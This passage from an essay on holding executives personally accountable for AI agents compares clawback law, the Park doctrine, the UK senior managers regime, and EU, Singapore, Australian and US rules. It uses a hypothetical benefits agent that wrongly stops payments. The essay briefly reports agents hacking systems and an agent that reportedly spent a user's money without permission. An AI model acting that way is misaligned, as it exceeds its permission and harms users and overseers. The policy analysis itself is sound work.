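Another part of the act comes much closer to strict answerability. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must give back a year's bonuses and profits from selling its shares, even if the misconduct was not theirs. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although the regulator had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to recover performance pay that executives received because of an accounting error, no matter who made the error.

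Taking back pay is easier to defend than removing a blameless person from office, since Jenkins would probably have earned less if the accounts had been right. The benefits agency could likewise take back any bonus the director received for clearing the backlog. It would not need to find the director at fault, and the director would stay in the job to explain what happened.

### Contaminated food and absent presidents

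American food and drug law goes further. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left the problem to subordinates he considered dependable. The court held that an executive with the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty without having taken part in it or known about it, though being powerless to prevent it is a defence.

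Park's total fine was $250, and he had some warning, because inspectors had written to him about the warehouse and found rats again two months later. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and the judge thought they had tolerated bad conditions for years. Courts can convict a manager without proof of fault, but they still tend to give heavier penalties to those more at fault.

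Under the rule in Park's case, the benefits agency's director and chief executive would be held responsible, because both had the power to limit the agent. The caseworker would be much less likely to be held responsible. This is a sensible way to choose who answers for harm. It is harder to tell whether the rule makes food safer, because inspections, recalls and lawsuits also push companies to be careful.

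### What bankers did when they had less to lose

Nineteenth-century New England offers the best comparison. Under the old law, a husband took control of most of his wife's movable property when they married, and his creditors could seize it. New laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. A banker whose bank failed could therefore lose his wife's money as well as his own if he had married the year before such a law, but not if he had married the year after.

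*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks from 1867 to 1880 whose managers had married before these laws with banks whose managers had married after them. Banks run by the protected managers borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

The men who married later were probably younger on average, and younger bankers may take more risks anyway. Some men may also have timed their weddings, or chosen wives, with the law in mind. However, Koudijs and colleagues found the strongest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if liability itself mattered. But the size of the reduction depended on whom a banker had married, so those men were not a random group either.

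These bankers paid when their bank lost money, whether or not they had been careless, so the study is some of the best evidence that a strict rule can reduce risk. In New England, the managers with less liability were slower to recognise losses, even though strict rules can encourage people to hide harm, as they do in the worked example. Perhaps the managers with more liability had made fewer bad loans and so had less to hide.

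Even so, a banker lost more money when the bank's losses were larger, and had gained from its risks in good years. A chief executive who resigns does not lose more in this way when the harm is greater, so the study is better evidence for making executives pay than for making them resign.

### Applying the banking regime to AI agents

British financial regulators do not plan special rules for AI. The FCA said it would rely on its existing rules, including the senior managers regime, and publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year (FOW, 2026).

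In July 2026 a review for the regulator, the FCA's *The Mills Review*, examined where the existing rules might break down. It sorts uses of AI by what the human does:

| Level | What the human does | How well the senior managers regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Works together with the AI | Works well |
| Consultant | Decides after the AI recommends | Works well, though people may need to challenge the AI |
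| Approver | Authorises what the AI has prepared | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | Monitors an AI that acts within set limits | Real human control becomes hard to demonstrate |

The caseworker in the benefits example is an approver, and would become an observer if the agent could suspend payments without approval. According to the review, it would still be clear at the observer level which senior manager was accountable, but that manager would find it harder to exercise control or prove that they had. The review cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's work on responsibility gaps here.

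This is awkward for a rule based on fault, which in the worked example depends on an inquiry being able to recognise poor oversight. The review predicts that this will become hardest where agents have the most freedom. It recommends clearer guidance on what "reasonable steps" means, and that firms keep testing AI after launch and build controls that detect when it goes beyond its expected limits. Simmons & Simmons note that the House of Commons Treasury Committee had already called for guidance on how the regime applies to AI.

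Some firms have complained that it is too burdensome to answer for AI systems that managers do not fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding. The FCA's argument is stronger. A director doesn't need to know how a language model produces a sentence to ask how many payments it can stop in a day. If nobody at the agency can answer, the director should not approve the model.

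Despite the complaint, no respondent to the review argued for changing the regime's basic model of accountability. That suggests large firms can tolerate having named managers, at least when the regulator has to prove fault and rarely does.

### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked in a parliamentary question what would lead the government to make the framework binding in high-risk sectors. In its answer, the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) said organizations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. The minister promised to keep watching how sectors used agents but did not say what would prompt that change.

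The advice would have covered the benefits agent, because stopping someone's income is a high-stakes action. But the agency could have claimed to follow it, since a caseworker reviewed every batch. A rule that requires human review can produce another moral crumple zone if it doesn't also require that reviewers have enough time.

Since 2024, government policy has required Australian agencies to designate accountable officials for AI. A new version from December 2025 added accountable owners for particular uses. The accountable officials answer for carrying out the policy, which is narrower than answering for whatever an AI system does. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* separately advises agencies to consider how to keep the agency or the relevant decision-maker responsible for decisions made with AI, and to plan what records of a decision-maker's reasoning they will keep.

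If an agency says the caseworker was the decision-maker, its chief executive can blame the caseworker. The policy sets no special penalty for the agency or the decision-maker, so discipline depends on the public service's ordinary code of conduct. That code could not be applied to most of the Robodebt officials because they had already left.

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for organizations that use AI. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* contrasts the act's prescriptive obligations for "high-risk" systems with Britain's looser approach. An AI system that a public authority uses to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits generally counts as high-risk. An organization that deploys such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for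 at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The act also mentions automation bias and requires a design that lets the overseer stop the system.

These deployer duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Breaking them can cost an organization up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The act does not make the system's overseer or the chief executive personally liable for the fine.

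The European approach therefore protects the caseworker better than most approaches do. A caseworker who has two minutes for 200 names lacks the support the act requires, and the agency would be in breach.

### American bills and existing law

In the United States, the main argument is over which company should pay. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the organization using its model is liable. In October, the administration's AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not specify the consequences.

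Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded to the OpenAI intrusions with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents. The penalties would apply to developers (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*) and also to operators (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then say, "But we're not responsible for it."

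At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. For other losses, he suggested letting victims sue under the main hacking law. He presumably treated death and injury differently because they are graver, and a resignation rule could make a similar distinction.

Hacking is a small part of what agents can do wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions an early OpenAI agent, Operator, that reportedly spent a user's money without permission. A law about hacking would not help that user. It also would not help the 4,000 claimants, because the agency's agent had permission to stop their payments.

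Other bills are broader but also focus on companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make leading AI companies report incidents and build the means to shut their models down. S. 5051 promotes standards for checking who authorised an agent and what it did. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects liability disputes anyway, for example when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction. The phrase "claimants who fail to cooperate" is ambiguous in this way.

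None of these bills is law. Shutdown controls and reliable logs would still help anyone judging an executive, because it is easier to prove that a company had no off switch than that its leaders supervised an agent badly.

### A call for personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis thinks companies can absorb fines too easily. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he draws on almost a decade leading Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He was legally responsible if the supplements hurt anyone, and says the worry made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist and want to hear bad news early.

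He wants consequences for AI executives who release a system knowing that it poses serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open whether liability should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would burden people at companies he partly owns. That makes it harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry, but one supplement company still isn't good evidence for it. His company might have been careful anyway, because customers can easily stop buying supplements.

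His test also gives people a reason to ask fewer questions, as does any rule based on what they know. His own account of running Nutrafol suggests the remedy, since he felt answerable for risks nobody had yet told him about. The British duty to take reasonable steps deals with this problem better than a test of knowledge does.

### The executive who resigned over an outage

Kelly Bayer Rosmarin was subject to such a rule, or at least to public pressure that had the same effect. She ran the Australian telephone company Optus when hackers stole customers' data in 2022. On 8 November 2023 its network failed for most of a day, which cut off about ten million people and stopped more than 2,000 from reaching emergency services. She appeared before a Senate committee nine days later and resigned on 20 November. She said she was resigning in the company's interests, much as Stephen Byers had cited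 the government's.

Critics mainly faulted Optus for preparing poorly for a failure and telling customers little on the day, and both were part of her job. Nobody suggested that she had caused the network fault. Her case fits Woodhouse's idea of role responsibility better than most of the ministerial cases do.

In September 2025, under her successor, a faulty network upgrade at Optus again blocked emergency calls, and officials linked the failure to several deaths. This shows that a company can replace its chief executive and keep a dangerous weakness. It doesn't prove that the resignation was useless, since the network might have been even worse under the old management.

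The former Optus CEO now argues that executives and boards are accountable for any AI agent acting in their company's name, just as they are for "a person five layers down". Information Age's *Former Optus CEO says execs responsible for bad AI agents* (2026) reports that she wants each agent to have clear objectives, written limits on what it may decide, and an accountable human owner who is alerted when it exceeds those limits.

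Bayer Rosmarin's advice is good, and Baum and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. She would profit if others took it, because she co-founded a company that manages AI agents. She did not tell the conference that executives should resign when an agent does harm.

### How the rules compare

| Rule or proposal | Who is named | What triggers a consequence | Is personal fault needed? | Consequence |
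|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | A senior manager for each area | The firm breaks a rule in that area | Yes, a failure to take reasonable steps | Fine, suspension or ban |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Chief executive and finance chief | A false certificate | Yes, for criminal penalties | Fine or prison |
| American rules on recovering pay | Senior executives | The company corrects its accounts | No | Return of some pay |
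| American food and drug law | Executives with power to prevent the harm | Unsafe or contaminated goods | No, but powerlessness is a defence | Usually a fine, sometimes prison |
| Singapore's agent framework | People chosen by the organization | None | Not applicable | None of its own |
| Australian government AI policy | Accountable officials and owners | None specific to AI | Yes, under the ordinary code of conduct | Ordinary discipline |
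| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversight | The deployer breaks its duties | Not applicable, since the organization pays | Fine on the organization |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators | Hacking by an agent | Depends on the final wording | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Tsetis's proposal | Executives behind the decision | Knowingly creating or hiding serious risk | Yes | Civil or criminal liability |
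| Bayer Rosmarin's proposal | A human owner, with executives and the board above | An agent exceeds its limits | Not specified | Review by the owner |

None of these rules or proposals requires anyone who was not at fault to resign. Two existing laws impose consequences on blameless executives, but both leave them in their posts. Only the British regime is designed to remove a manager from a whole industry for poor supervision, and the regulator must first prove its case.

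### Objections to naming a manager

Organizations may name a junior employee and leave them to take the blame. The British banking regime guards against this by limiting its heaviest duties to the firm's most senior people and by requiring managers to oversee whatever they delegate. AI rules that let the deployer choose any owner lack this protection.

Job titles are a poor guide to who should be named. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, separate doing or approving work from having the authority to accept whatever risk remains. An organization can have many approvers and still leave the final decision to one person who can overrule them all. The framework is theoretical and they have not yet tested it, but it suggests checking whether the director could launch the benefits agent after the owner refused. If so, the director should be a named owner too.

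Another worry is that executives will insure themselves. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees or to insure against its fines, though insurance can still pay a manager's legal costs. When an American company recovers performance pay from an executive after an accounting error, it may not reimburse the executive. Insurance cannot restore a lost post, but generous severance compensates a manager much as insurance would, so a resignation rule would need to limit severance. Insurance that compensates the people harmed does not raise the same concern, and an insurer may refuse to cover an agency that has never tested its AI agent.

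Good candidates might refuse the job, as in Dewan and Myatt's model of a shrinking talent pool. Banks can offer higher pay in return for more personal risk, but a benefits agency usually cannot. The danger is real under a strict rule, because no amount of care would protect the manager. A rule based on fault deters careful people less, provided they believe the inquiry will be fair. The British reforms are a response more to complaints about cost and slow approvals than to any proven shortage of managers. Leaving also does not always end a career. Bayer Rosmarin, for example, now runs Australian Unity, a large member-owned organization.

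The best-supported objection to naming a responsible manager is that it becomes a paperwork exercise. British firms spent years issuing annual certificates that the regulators now propose to abolish, and many banks with complete files could not describe what misconduct would look like in their own business. Signing an AI certificate could become the same kind of formality for a chief executive.

The remedy is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. A regulator could run the agent on old cases with known answers, or call the named owner without warning and ask them to stop the agent, which they couldn't do with signed forms alone.
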